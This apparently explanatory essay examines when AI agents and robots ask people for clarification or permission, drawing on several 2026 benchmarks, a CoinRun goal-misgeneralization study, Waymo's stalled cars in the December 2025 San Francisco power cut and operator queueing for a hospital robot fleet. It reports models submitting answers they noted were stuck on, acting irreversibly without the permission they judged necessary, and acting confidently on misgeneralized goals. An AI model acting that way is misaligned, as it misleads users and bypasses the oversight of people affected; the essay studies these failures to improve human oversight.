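Many agents can ask a question at any time but seldom do when they should. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed essential details from 300 programming and database tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying what counted as quick. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the details, but only 4% to 24% when details were missing and they had to decide whether to ask.

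The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its answer anyway. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude's questions covered 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, and 11% when it saw only the task description. A hospital therefore can't rely on the robot to ask all its questions before it sets off, although asking the fire officer about edge cases beforehand will leave fewer for later.

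Training can improve how a model asks questions. The researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on databases also helped with programming. The penalty matters because Gemini 3 Flash, after training on examples of asking for clarification, asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

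Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents use a computer on behalf of simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) did so in more than 5% of information-finding tasks. Across all models and tasks, 53% of questions were about something the user had already said, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out.

Agents also ask for permission less often than their own judgements suggest they should. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models situations such as a request to clean up a downloads folder, where moving a file to the bin is reversible but deleting it permanently is not. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite said it should ask permission 47.5% of the time when shown a proposed action, but asked 4.2% of the time when doing the task itself. The rate fell for all ten models, though the two tests differed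 in several ways and the study can't separate their effects.

The three models tested did much better when a written policy stated which actions needed approval, making the right choice at least 97% of the time. The cases were short and artificial, but the results suggest that "ask before entering a lift during an alarm" will work better than "ask if you are unsure".

### Confident and wrong

A robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain can make a mistake without asking. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learns to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The agent could ask an expert for help whenever its choice of action seemed uncertain, but it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments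 worked significantly better.

The researchers also tried a detector for unusual scenes that used the agent's own internal representation of the game. It did about as well as asking at random, probably because the agent could win during training by running right and so never learned to represent the coin. Without that information, the detector could not recognize a coin in the middle of the level as unusual.

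These were small agents, and a modern robot will represent far more of its surroundings. But a robot that has learned to treat sound as irrelevant could keep driving during a fire alarm with complete confidence. The alarm system could instead directly signal a separate program that stops the delivery, regardless of how confident the robot is.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 caused the San Francisco power cut described in the first section. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and a fallback of having a person confirm the car's choice. Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road.

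The rule worked better than the fallback, which was to request confirmation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo manager later told city officials the cars had got through the early stages without many problems. But by evening, so many cars were sending requests that the system became overloaded.

*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that company data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some of these cars may have been stuck in traffic rather than waiting for an answer. People trying to move the cars also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

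Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. Stopping to ask is cautious for a single car, but hundreds of cars doing it at once can block a city.

When Waymo paused the service, it told its cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back in waves. It then began sending information about regional outages to the whole fleet so cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would revise the confirmation checks to suit its larger fleet, improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

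The information about outages helps with power cuts, but not with every event that affects many cars. Campbell reports that eleven months later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because of the flooded streets mentioned earlier.

### When every robot asks at once

Suppose the hospital has 18 robots and one operator, who takes two minutes to answer a question. If each robot asks about once a day, at unrelated times, it will rarely have to wait for the operator to finish with another robot. But if a fire makes all 18 ask at once, the last answer arrives after 36 minutes. Records from ordinary days would not show this delay. A second operator would cut it only to 18 minutes.

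When several agents share one person, choosing which to answer first can help. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove that ranking agents by separate scores isn't always best, because the right order depends on all the questions waiting. An agent with other work may do better to ask early and keep working while it waits. In simulations, the paper's method for coordinating requests cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

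Their model gives each agent a different question, but in a fire most of the robots would have the same one. The operator could answer it once for the whole fleet in two minutes. Some robots would still need individual attention. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some of the stranded cars in San Francisco were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately can't easily plan that order.

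The robots also need something safe to do if nobody answers. After ten seconds, say, a robot could move to the side of the corridor, away from doors and lifts, and wait there. It should be able to do this without a network, since a fire may cut that too. The hospital also must check that there is enough space for all 18 robots, and give them somewhere else to go if the holding room is full. It should hold a drill with the whole fleet running and nobody answering, because a drill with one robot and an attentive operator would test none of this.
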